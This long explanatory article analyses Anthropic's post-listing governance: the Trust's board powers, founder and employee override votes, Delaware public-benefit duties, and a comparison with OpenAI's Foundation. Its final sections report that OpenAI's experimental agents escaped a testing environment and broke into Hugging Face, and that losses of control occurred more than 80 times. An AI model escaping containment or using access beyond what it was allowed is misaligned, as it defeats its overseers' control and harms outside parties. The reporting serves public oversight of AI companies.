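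Reuters did not name the committee's other members. Dario and Daniela Amodei are the only founders known to sit on the board. The founders could therefore control a committee of three only if both joined it, or if one joined and had the support of a director whom Founder LLC had helped to elect.

The exemption fits Anthropic badly because it assumes that the controlling holder can ignore the nominating committee. At Anthropic, the committee can block the controlling holder's choice for the seat that completes the majority. The Trust's voting power legally allows an executive to sit on a committee that limits that power. The arrangement recalls OpenAI in 2023, when Altman took part in discussions about whether Toner, one of the directors supervising him, should keep her seat. However, Anthropic's committee has a formal say over only one seat and cannot remove that director without the Trust.

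### Does the Trust control a majority?

The Trust chooses a majority of the board in the sense that nobody can fill the seventh seat without its nomination. The founders can therefore never choose four directors by themselves. If the trustees and the committee agree on a candidate, the board has four members whom the Trust picked.

The claim is weaker when the trustees and founders disagree, which is when it would matter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go through the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". Under the consent rule, the Trust could replace three directors on its own, but could replace the fourth only if the committee consented. From November 2024 until the change, the phase-in entitled it to replace three of the five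 directors, a majority, without anyone's permission. The share of directors it could replace on its own thus fell from 60% in the original plan to 43%.

A vacancy would also limit the Trust. If the seventh director resigned during a dispute over whether to release a model, and the committee refused everyone the trustees nominated, the board would have six members, three chosen by the Trust and three elected with the founders' votes. A motion normally fails on a tie, so a three-three vote on dismissing the chief executive would leave him in place. The same tie would stop the founders' side from getting board approval for anything the Trust's directors opposed, such as a merger. Neither side could control the board, but the existing executives would continue to run the company day to day.

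Neither the Trust nor the committee can remove the seventh director alone, so this director is probably freer than anyone else on the board to vote against the people who agreed to their appointment. The best argument for the rule is that a director who needs both sides' approval to get the job, but neither side's to keep it, could be a trusted tie-breaker. The drawback is that the founders can reject in advance anyone they expect to side with the Trust in a crisis.

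The board may also be able to change the committee, since boards ordinarily appoint their own committees by majority vote. Unless Anthropic's charter reserves places for the founders, four directors could vote to appoint new members to the nominating committee, who might then approve the Trust's nominees. The Trust's three directors would need a fourth vote, either from the seventh director or from one elected by stockholders. So the Trust might be able to overcome the veto with the seventh director's support, but it could not rely on that support if it wanted to replace that director.

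### When the founders leave

The founder share is temporary, unlike the Trust's share. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. When the transition ends, Anthropic cancels the founder share and the employee voting shares without payment. The founders' majority would therefore end about a year and a half after their number in Founder LLC fell below three.

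A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* put the delay at about three years. The shorter estimate is more detailed, and Lichtenberg also gave the 90-day figure, but not the length of the transition. The Straits Times added that the count includes the founders' "successors". If departing founders can pass on their places, the founder share could outlast the careers of all seven founders.

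Once it lapses, holders of Class A stock will elect the stockholders' directors at one vote per share. As a different safeguard, Anthropic plans to divide the board at that point into three groups of similar size, KSL reported. Each group will serve a three-year term, so only one will come up for election each year. With seven directors, the groups would probably have two, two and three members. Companies once widely used this arrangement, called a staggered board, to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer of shares cannot replace all the directors at one meeting. Most large American companies now elect every director annually, which lets shareholders respond faster to poor management.

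A staggered board could also limit the Trust's power to dismiss a Class T director. Under Delaware law, stockholders can ordinarily remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the charter did not protect the Trust's power to dismiss a director over a disagreement, the trustees might have to wait up to three years for the director's term to end.

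The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold the founder share, and that the Trust will run it once enough of them have left. The first prediction is easier to accept, because the founders manage the company as well as electing directors. The second would require the trustees to be able to fill the seventh seat. If the consent rule outlasted the founder share, they would still need the nominating committee's agreement, and their influence would depend on who had replaced the founders on the committee.

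## Who can overrule or abolish the Trust?

The Trust can choose directors only because Anthropic's charter and several contracts give it that right, and whoever can amend those documents can take the right away. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could do this against the trustees' wishes. Since the listing, the founders and employees together can probably do it, though there is less evidence for the new rule than for the old one.

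### Three ways to change the 2023 design

According to Morley and colleagues, the charter, the Trust Agreement (the contract that sets the Trust's internal rules) and the main agreements between the Trust and the company all shared one set of amendment procedures. These covered any change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. There were three ways to make such a change:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on it.
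- The trustees and the directors could agree on it, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of the stockholders could make it without the trustees.

The lawyers do not explain why the directors' role ended when it did. The likely reason is that once the trustees choose most of the directors, needing the directors' agreement does little to limit the trustees, who could extend their own powers without asking any investor. The trustees gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, and after that every material change needed stockholders' votes.

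The third procedure is the stockholder override, which the lawyers call "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions that protects stockholders' interests. Anthropic put more weight on the novelty of the structure. It wrote that people rarely get something like this right at the first attempt, but that the Trust also had to withstand attempts to get around it while the stakes were high. The trustees would usually help to fix a flaw in the design, and Anthropic expected them to consent to most adjustments, so the override is needed only when the trustees are themselves the problem or stockholders think they are.

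The required majority was to grow over time because Anthropic would have more experience with the Trust and less need to correct it, and because Anthropic's technology would be more powerful, making a firm commitment more important.

Anthropic presumably used one of these procedures when it rewrote the Trust's rights for the listing. If the old rules still applied in 2026, stockholders must have approved the change, either with the trustees' consent or over their objection. Consent is much more likely, because Anthropic would have struggled to present the trustees to new shareholders as an independent check if it had just overridden them. In that case the trustees agreed to reduce the Trust's power, since they can apparently replace only three of seven directors on their own under the new design.

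### The argument that the Trust may be powerless

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the size of the supermajority in 2023. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, used that omission as the basis for his 2024 case that the Trust may be powerless. Without the percentage, he argued, outsiders could not tell whether the override was an emergency measure or an ordinary means of control. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold a large fraction of the shares, and investors who cared mainly about profit might then easily reach a supermajority.

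He added that the power would matter even if stockholders never used it, because trustees who expected to lose their authority if they angered investors would avoid angering them. He also suspected that investors had another way to control the trustees, since according to the lawyers' essay, the company and groups of stockholders that had held enough stock for long enough could "enforce" the Trust.

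Finally, he took Anthropic's silence as a sign that the numbers were embarrassing, because the company could easily have published a few percentages. He objected to Anthropic citing the Trust as a safeguard while withholding the terms on which others could remove it. He did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible, since somebody might need to step in if it collapsed or acted illegitimately, and investors might need some reassurance.

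One commenter on the post thought "powerless" was a great overstatement. The word would fit, in this commenter's view, only if investors could easily stop the Trust from overriding their financial interests, for example with a simple majority, and the commenter put the chance of that below 5%. Another commenter asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Altman, since it had the legal right to do so but could not keep him out. The first commenter replied that the dismissal might have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, and that prediction markets had put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50% for long periods. A third objected that those odds might only reflect what the bettors did not know, such as how strong Microsoft's position was.

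The dispute is partly about a word, but it shows a weakness in relying on formal thresholds alone. A high threshold makes the legal threat to the trustees less credible without reducing the kind of pressure that OpenAI's directors faced.

Another commenter suggested that the Trust's protections might instead be strong, and that Anthropic kept them secret for fear of reminding investors of the chaos at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman replied that Dario Amodei had openly described investors' alarm that "this body of random people" might act against shareholder value. That weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a general remark about nervous investors reveals much less than a published voting rule would.

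### The votes that the charter required

Stein-Perlman soon obtained the charter and quoted its rules in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter gave stockholders two ways to reach the required vote, which it called the "Transfer Approval Threshold". They could vote in three separate groups, each of which had to approve, or all vote together. Preferred stock in the table is the kind investors usually receive when they fund a private company.

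| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate votes, all required** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Or one combined vote** | | |
| All stock with general voting rights | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Non-voting preferred stock did not count in the combined vote or the separate votes. The combined vote also excluded any votes attached to the Trust's own Class T stock.

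Anthropic had written that the required supermajorities would increase as the Trust's power phased in. Under the charter, they rose once, a year after the "Final Phase-In Date", the date the Trust gained the right to its third seat. Stockholders could therefore override the trustees under the easier rules for the first year in which the trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board.

The word "supermajority" also fits the separate votes poorly, because until November 2025 they required only a bare majority of each group. AI Lab Watch said Anthropic's description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to this rule, but Anthropic may have meant the Trust Agreement.

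Separate votes also protected the Trust by requiring people with different interests to agree. If the seven founders' voting stock was divided as evenly as their holdings were in 2026, an override needed the support of four founders before November 2025 and six afterwards. The Series A investors had their own veto. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* listed Jaan Tallinn among the investors in Anthropic's 2021 fundraising, which it put at $124 million. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded work on the dangers of AI for many years. A commercial investor who wanted to abolish the Trust through the separate votes would have had to persuade people like him.

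### How large a holding could block an override?

In a company with 1,000 shares, each with one vote, an override by combined vote would need 850 votes under the rules from November 2025, so holders of 151 shares could block it. The earlier rules required 750 votes, so blocking an override took 251 shares.

Nolan (2026), in Fortune, valued Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly $135 billion in June 2026, when the whole company was valued at $965 billion. That is 14% of the company, or 140 of the 1,000 shares. If all of Google's shares had carried votes, it could have blocked an override with any ally holding another 11 shares, slightly more than 1% of the company.

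The result changes if some investors hold shares without votes. If the large commercial investors own 400 of the 1,000 shares and none of these can vote, only 600 votes remain. An override then needs 510 votes, and 91 can block it. The founders, who owned roughly a tenth of Anthropic in 2026, would have about 100 votes. They could block the combined vote on their own, which they could not do if all 1,000 shares voted.

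Non-voting stock also makes an override easier. In this example, supporters of an override need 510 shares, barely half the company, instead of 850. So taking votes away from Google and Amazon does not by itself make the Trust safer. The investors with the most money at stake can no longer vote for or against an override, which leaves the decision to founders, employees with voting shares and smaller investors.

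Either kind of vote was enough for an override, so opponents had to defeat both. An outside investor with 91 of the 600 votes could block the combined vote but still lose the separate ones, unless it held more than a quarter of the later investors' voting preferred stock. The founders were in a stronger position because the separate votes could not succeed without their support.

Outsiders could not apply this arithmetic precisely to the real company. In the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman reported that he had tried to work out who held how many votes and concluded that public information did not allow it. Some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, and he could not tell which investors had which. The totals also kept changing. Nolan reported that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones.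 Amazon held part of its position as convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, on terms the companies had not disclosed.

### What the charter corrected

The charter answered some of Stein-Perlman's objections. He tentatively concluded that the voting threshold was "super reasonable". An independent person told him that the enforcement clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious, but the explanation is consistent with the lawyers' essay, which cites the Delaware statute on purpose trusts for the clause. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue when trustees misuse their powers, so the law has to let someone else sue.

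According to AI Lab Watch, amending the parts of the charter that protect the Trust also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On the original five-member board, that meant four directors. Once the Trust had filled its three seats, an override would have needed votes from at least two directors whom the trustees had chosen and could remove. When the board grew to seven, an override would have needed six votes, so any two directors could have blocked it.

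This made the override much weaker than Anthropic's description implied. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* wondered how stockholders could call a vote to undo the Class T stock once the Trust had chosen three directors. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment ordinarily starts with a board resolution, and trustees who saw an override coming could have replaced any of their directors who seemed likely to support it.

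The protection depended on the Trust using its rights. With only one of its directors on a full board of five, the Trust could not have stopped the other four from approving an amendment. The protection also covered only the charter. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the Trust Agreement remained unpublished and might contain an easier way to change the arrangement. The lawyers' statement that all the documents used "a single, harmonized set of processes" makes a much easier way unlikely, but only the contract itself could confirm this.

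From July 2024, the charter also required Anthropic to give the trustees five calendar days to intervene before it sold or transferred stock with 50% or more of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold, though he admitted that he did not know what this would cost the company. Under the 50% rule, Anthropic could have issued large blocks of voting stock to sympathetic buyers, each below the threshold, until there were enough votes for an override, without ever having to notify the trustees. Five days is also short, about as long as the OpenAI crisis lasted. In that time, trustees with other full-time jobs would have had to take legal advice and, if necessary, replace directors.

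One clause appeared to go further than all of these by ruling out any override through the charter. On Stein-Perlman's reading, the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not disempower its holder before then. He called this reading "crazy", suspected he had misunderstood the clause, and left it out of his assessment.

Stein-Perlman concluded that the lack of anything bad in the charter was a small point in Anthropic's favour, but that all his concerns remained in some form. He acknowledged that he was not equipped to spot a well-hidden loophole. His reading is still good evidence for the thresholds, which he quoted in full, but weaker evidence that nothing elsewhere in the documents undermined them.

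### What changed at the listing

These formulas could not have stayed the same after the listing, because they counted preferred stock, which normally turns into common stock when a company goes public.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. The employees would vote through employee voting shares, which vote only on limited matters. The prospectus's cover does not list those matters or give a percentage for changing the Trust's powers, and it leaves the shares' terms to the later sections on governance and capital stock. Mowshowitz's reading fits the cover and explains why employees would need a special class of votes, but it remains one blogger's interpretation. "Overrule" might also mean reversing a particular decision, although amending the Trust's rights is the more natural meaning given the 2023 design.

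The published numbers show why the founders might need the employees' support. The founder share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and the founders can also vote their own Class A shares, which make up roughly a tenth of the company. If non-voting Class N stock made up 30% of all shares, the founders would hold about a seventh of Class A. That would add seven percentage points, bringing their total to about 57%.

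If an ordinary majority could change the Trust's powers, the founders could do so alone. Employee votes can matter only if the threshold is higher, the founder share counts for less on this question, or employees vote separately. The founders would be about ten percentage points short of a two-thirds threshold and 28 points short of the old 85% threshold. These figures only illustrate the gap that employee votes would have to fill.

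Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic allots the employee voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares each employee has pledged to charity. The company had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, but a recent recruit who had pledged nothing would have little or no say. Early employees with large holdings and large pledges probably have most of these votes. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, has no part in directing the founder share because, as Wise reported, he does not belong to Founder LLC.

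Tying votes to pledges has some merit. People who have promised their shares to charity have less to gain personally when the price rises, so they may be more willing than other stockholders to accept a costly safety decision. They still have some reason to want a higher price, since it means more money for the causes they chose. They also work for the founders, so an employee who voted to protect the Trust from an override would be voting against the people who run the company.

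On this reading, the power to override the Trust has moved from investors to insiders. Under the 2023 rules, founders who wanted to abolish the Trust needed the agreement of both the Series A investors and later investors, or else 85% of all votes. They could now seek support from their own staff instead.

The board may still provide some protection. If a change to the Trust's powers needs a charter amendment, Delaware law ordinarily requires the directors to approve it first, and an ordinary majority of the seven-member board is four votes. The three directors elected with the founders' votes would need one more, and the obvious candidate is the seventh director. The trustees could replace the three directors they control outright, but apparently could not remove the seventh on their own to prevent an override. If Anthropic kept the old requirement for 75% of the board, the founders' side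 would need six votes, and the trustees would be much safer.

The employee voting shares lapse when the founder share does, so the coalition of founders and employees must end by then. Afterward, public shareholders, including large investment funds, could become the main threat to the Trust.

### If the Class T stock ends or changes hands

Anthropic also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. Reuters' report on the filing, carried by KSL, said the aim was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the stock passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose".

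The concern is reasonable because, while the founder share exists, a buyer could not get the influence of the Trust's one share by buying ordinary shares at any price. The 2023 design did not allow the Trust to sell its stock, but a court case, a change in the law or an amendment could conceivably transfer it to someone else.

The remaining protection would be modest. Directors would still have the duties of any PBC's directors, but Anthropic's founders had thought those duties too weak without the Trust. If a new holder of the Class T stock wanted only profit, the directors it elected would have a duty that it did not want them to perform.

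If the Class T stock were abolished altogether, stockholders with general voting rights would elect every director under Delaware's default rule. Unless Anthropic's charter provides otherwise, the founder share would then decide all seven seats instead of three. This gives the founders a strong position in any negotiation with the trustees, who risk losing their whole role.

### Does an override make the trustees' position safer?

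OpenAI's directors lost their seats under pressure, without anyone using a legal power to remove them. No rule set how much opposition was enough to force them out.

One advantage of a written override is that the trustees know how much opposition can remove them and can answer anyone who has less. Under the 2024 charter, trustees facing angry investors with 60% of the votes could have replied that the investors had agreed to a much higher threshold. An accepted procedure may also calm investors, because they know that a few strangers can't hold power over them permanently, an assurance OpenAI's investors lacked.

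The trustees also need some check, because they choose their own successors. They might neglect to fill board seats for years, come under the influence of a competitor or a government, or install directors who would wreck the company for no public benefit. Without an override, stockholders would have to persuade a court that the trustees had broken the Trust's rules, which would be difficult if the trustees had merely used poor judgement.

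But stockholders can use an override just as easily against trustees who are doing their job. Suppose the Trust's directors vote to hold back a new model because the safety tests are incomplete, and Anthropic loses billions of dollars and its best customers because of the delay. Stockholders who disagree need only enough votes. They don't have to show that the directors were wrong, no outsider has to confirm that the trustees behaved badly, and nothing in the published thresholds requires stockholders to give a reason.

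The override is both a safeguard and a threat, and who holds the votes determines which is more likely. The 2023 version gave investors a large share of the votes, but it also required very broad agreement and, for charter changes, the consent of most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the current version as protecting the trustees well against investors who want faster releases and higher profits, but poorly against the founders.

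OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive and staff as much as to Microsoft. Almost all the staff wanted the directors to resign, so a binding employee vote that week would have passed almost any threshold and removed Toner and McCauley without negotiation. Anthropic's rule instead weights votes by charitable pledges and requires several founders to agree, so a chief executive could not use it alone. In a real crisis, however, the founders and senior staff would probably be on the same side.

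The override makes the Trust depend on the good intentions of the founders it is supposed to check. Supporters can reply that the founders created the Trust voluntarily, have pledged most of their wealth to charity and would override only trustees who had gone badly wrong. That may be true, but people who don't already trust the founders still have reason to worry about the override, and those who do gain little from the Trust.

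A delay would give trustees who were in the right time to explain themselves before they lost their powers. Delaware companies must generally give stockholders at least ten days' notice of a meeting, about twice as long as OpenAI's crisis lasted. But stockholders with enough votes can sometimes act by written consent without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. A fixed waiting period and a duty to publish reasons would make it harder to override good trustees in haste, while still allowing stockholders to override bad ones.

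## What do the directors owe the public, and who can enforce it?

Stockholders can sue Anthropic's directors even if they lack the votes to override the trustees, but members of the public cannot, although the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity. This was true under the 2023 design and is still true after the listing. The listing lowered the minimum amount of stock a person needs in order to sue, from about $19 billion worth in Anthropic's last months as a private company to $2 million worth now.

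### The duty to balance

Sections 362 and 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, part of the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter (sections 361 to 368), require directors to balance profit, the interests of people the company affects and the public purpose, but do not rank the three. A board that gave most weight to safety in one decision and to profit in the next would not obviously break the law.

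Section 365 also limits who can complain, since directors owe no duty to people merely for having an interest in the public benefit or being affected by the company's conduct. When a decision involves the balance, directors meet their duties to the corporation and its stockholders if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

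If Anthropic's board delayed a new model by three months for more safety tests and lost $5 billion in sales, a stockholder might sue. The directors would win if they had studied the test results and the forecasts, had no private reason to want the delay, and made a choice that a sensible person could have made. They would win on the same grounds if they released the model on time with some tests unfinished and a stockholder worried about safety sued, so the law protects an incautious board from its investors as much as a cautious one.

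The statute requires directors to balance the company's public benefit purpose with other interests, but almost any considered decision satisfies that duty, and the people it is meant to benefit cannot enforce it. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, was right in practice, though not strictly, when he told Time in 2024 that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He added that he knew of no way to sue directors on behalf of the public interest for neglecting the purpose.

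Under the condition about conflicts of interest, owning the company's stock counts as a conflict in these decisions only if it would also count in an ordinary company. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* put each co-founder's remaining stake at more than $18 billion at the top of the planned price range. Even with stakes that large, a court would ordinarily treat Dario and Daniela Amodei as disinterested when they vote as directors on whether to release a model.

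Directors who got the balance wrong would probably not have to pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies adopt such a clause. Under section 365, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A court could still order the company to change course.

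The requirement to be informed has more force. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without a full inquiry, and directors of a public benefit corporation who did the same could lose the statute's protection. Anthropic's board therefore has a legal reason to investigate before acting against a chief executive.

### How much stock does a stockholder need to sue?

Under section 367, stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests only if they, alone or together, own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. For a company listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million on the day they sue, whichever is less.

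Katz (2026), in *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*, reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. A plaintiff would need 24,097 shares to reach $2,000,000 at that price, or 20,000 if the price rose to $100.

The 2% rule would have been far harder to meet. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) put the number of shares outstanding after the offering at about 13.20 billion, and 2% of that is 264 million shares, worth $21.9 billion. The share count comes from a weak source, a repost of financial commentary. But an error in it would not change which rule applies, because 2% of a company is worth less than $2 million only if the whole company is worth less than $100 million.

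Stockholders can pool their holdings to sue, so 200 people with $10,000 each could bring a case. They can do almost nothing with their votes while the founder share exists. A Los Angeles Times columnist wrote that shareholders could do "Nothing" if Anthropic's management proved unequal to its task, but that overlooks their right to sue.

The ordinary rules for derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf, also apply. Plaintiffs must generally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so a campaign group could not buy shares after a bad decision to challenge it. Plaintiffs must also usually ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that asking would be pointless.

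The Trust probably cannot sue under section 367, because its one share has no claim on the company's value and is neither 2% of the stock nor worth $2 million.

### Why the right to sue does little for the public

Only investors can sue, and a costly safety decision reduces the value of their shares, so the most likely plaintiff is someone who thinks the directors did too much for the public. A stockholder who thought the directors had done too little would have to show that they were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have approved their decision. Any damages from a derivative suit would go to Anthropic, not to anyone it had harmed.

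Such a plaintiff would also need evidence. Section 366 requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only to its stockholders and at least once every two years, a period in which Anthropic can release several generations of models. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses its own success. A charter can require more frequent statements, publication or an outside certifier, but the statute does not.

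Public benefit is also much harder to measure than profit, as an Associated Press story in La Nación pointed out. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the AP that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really believe their work is good for humanity, and that someone immersed in that environment might not ask the right questions about how to measure the benefit. Directors who sincerely shared the belief would easily pass the legal test, because it depends on their process and on whether the decision was irrational.

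Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, by a *Los Angeles Times* columnist's count, but it also warns investors that the company "cannot assure" them it will achieve that purpose. A stockholder who complained that Anthropic had failed humanity would have bought the shares after that warning.

### When public benefit becomes costly

PBC status helps directors most when they want to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, illustrated this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, he said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. "This is the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid", he said. As a PBC, Twitter might have had to consider more than the price.

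Twitter's directors would not have been obliged to refuse Musk's offer, even if they had weighed its effect on public debate. Twitter's users would have had no claim against them for selling. Stockholders could have sued over a refusal, but would probably have lost.

A buyer who wanted Anthropic's models without its safety testing might one day make a similar offer. For now, the founders could presumably vote down a merger with their 50.1%, whatever the directors thought. The directors' freedom to refuse will matter more once the founder share has lapsed and public shareholders can accept a high price.

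Kreps argued that the "real test" will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Until then the three interests mostly align, and any competent board can satisfy all of them. She expects competition to provide the test. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models more cautious about dangerous questions, while open Chinese models will probably answer whatever a customer asks. She wondered whether the American companies would rethink some of their guardrails if customers started to leave for those models.

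Other PBCs offer little experience to draw on. The few that are listed include the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. All are much smaller than Anthropic, and none has had to choose between revenue and a risk to the public on anything like the scale Anthropic might face.

The law would permit either answer to Kreps's question, so the outcome would depend on who the directors were and who could replace them. Anthropic created the Trust for this reason. The trustees can remove a director who neglects the public without proving anything to a court, although since the listing they can apparently do this alone for only three of the seven seats.

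### Who can enforce the Trust?

Only the company and its large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trustees' own duty to see that Anthropic strikes the balance responsibly. Morley and colleagues did not state how much stock the Trust Agreement requires them to hold, or for how long. Reports of the listing have not mentioned a change to this rule.

The rule covers trustees who do too little as well as those who do too much, but the people entitled to enforce it have much more reason to act in the second case. If the trustees left one of their board seats empty for a year, Anthropic's executives and largest investors could go to court, but they would lose little by letting the seat stay empty. If the trustees replaced directors to stop a profitable product, the same people would have billions of dollars at stake. The founders may well care enough about the mission to want active trustees,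 but if they stopped caring, nobody else could act for the public.

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, but Anthropic's lawyers based the Trust on the section of the Delaware code that covers non-charitable purpose trusts, which leaves the attorney general no obvious role. The statute lets the people who write such a trust name its enforcers. Anthropic could have added an outside body, such as a university or research institute, as an enforcer, but apparently chose not to.

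### OpenAI's duty to "all of humanity"

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Anthropic's purpose also refers to humanity, but no official represents humanity in dealings with Anthropic.

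An attorney general cannot settle a boardroom fight in five days, but has real power over slower changes such as a restructuring. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation. Jennings says the two attorneys general prompted OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation beneath it.

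Both offices then set conditions before agreeing in October 2025 not to object. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would prioritise safety, keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and keep OpenAI in California. The department's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the detailed terms, and neither side can end that agreement alone.

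| | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them | The Trust and other stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the stockholders' vote |
| What directors weigh on safety and security | Only the mission | All three interests |
| Who outside management and the company's board can halt a release | The Foundation's safety committee | Nobody |
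| Required report on the public purpose | Public, at least once a year | To stockholders, at least every two years, unless the charter requires more |
| Notice to a state before a change of control or purpose | 21 days, to California | No special notice under PBC law |
| Who can go to court over the public purpose | The attorneys general | Stockholders with shares worth $2 million |

The Foundation's power, like the Trust's, rests on a special class of stock. OpenAI's PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or give other stock a vote on directors. California can hire experts to examine the changes that require notice, at the Foundation's expense. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

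The rule on safety decisions is the biggest legal difference between the two companies. OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety or security questions, whereas Anthropic's directors must consider them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's PBC status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and said it could lead some investors to discount the stock. But OpenAI's business is also a PBC, and it has accepted a stricter safety duty than Anthropic's, which a public official can enforce.

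### Have the conditions worked?

Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. Testimony in *Musk v. Altman* has since provided some evidence. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said that nobody had resisted. His account shows the committee acting, but not which models it delayed or why.

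The Foundation's independence is still in question. A commentator quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) expected a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but thought much depended on how far the two boards overlapped. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the Trust's first trustees. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

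The Foundation's hardest test came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The campaigners behind the 2025 open letter could not establish whether the safety committee had known about earlier escapes (Not For Private Gain, 2026). They found no public evidence that the Foundation had its own staff to oversee the PBC, and noted that the committee's members are part-time directors. The directors' strict duty to consider only the mission is of limited use if they do not know what the company is doing.

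The attorneys general responded within months. California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served its own subpoena. Two weeks later, three days before Anthropic's listing, California sued the Foundation and the PBC.

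The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office and would continue to. No court has ruled on the claims.

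If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, it reflects badly on the 2025 agreement as well as on OpenAI. The memorandum promised California regular meetings with the company's senior staff and timely information about its operations, but a year later the state complained that it could not find out how many incidents there had been. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office thought the known attacks might be "just the tip of the iceberg".

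California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, so the lawsuit does not depend on OpenAI's special promises. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the remedies the state wants, including court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total penalties. A court could count violations differently, but the orders and the surrender of profits would probably hurt OpenAI more than the penalties.

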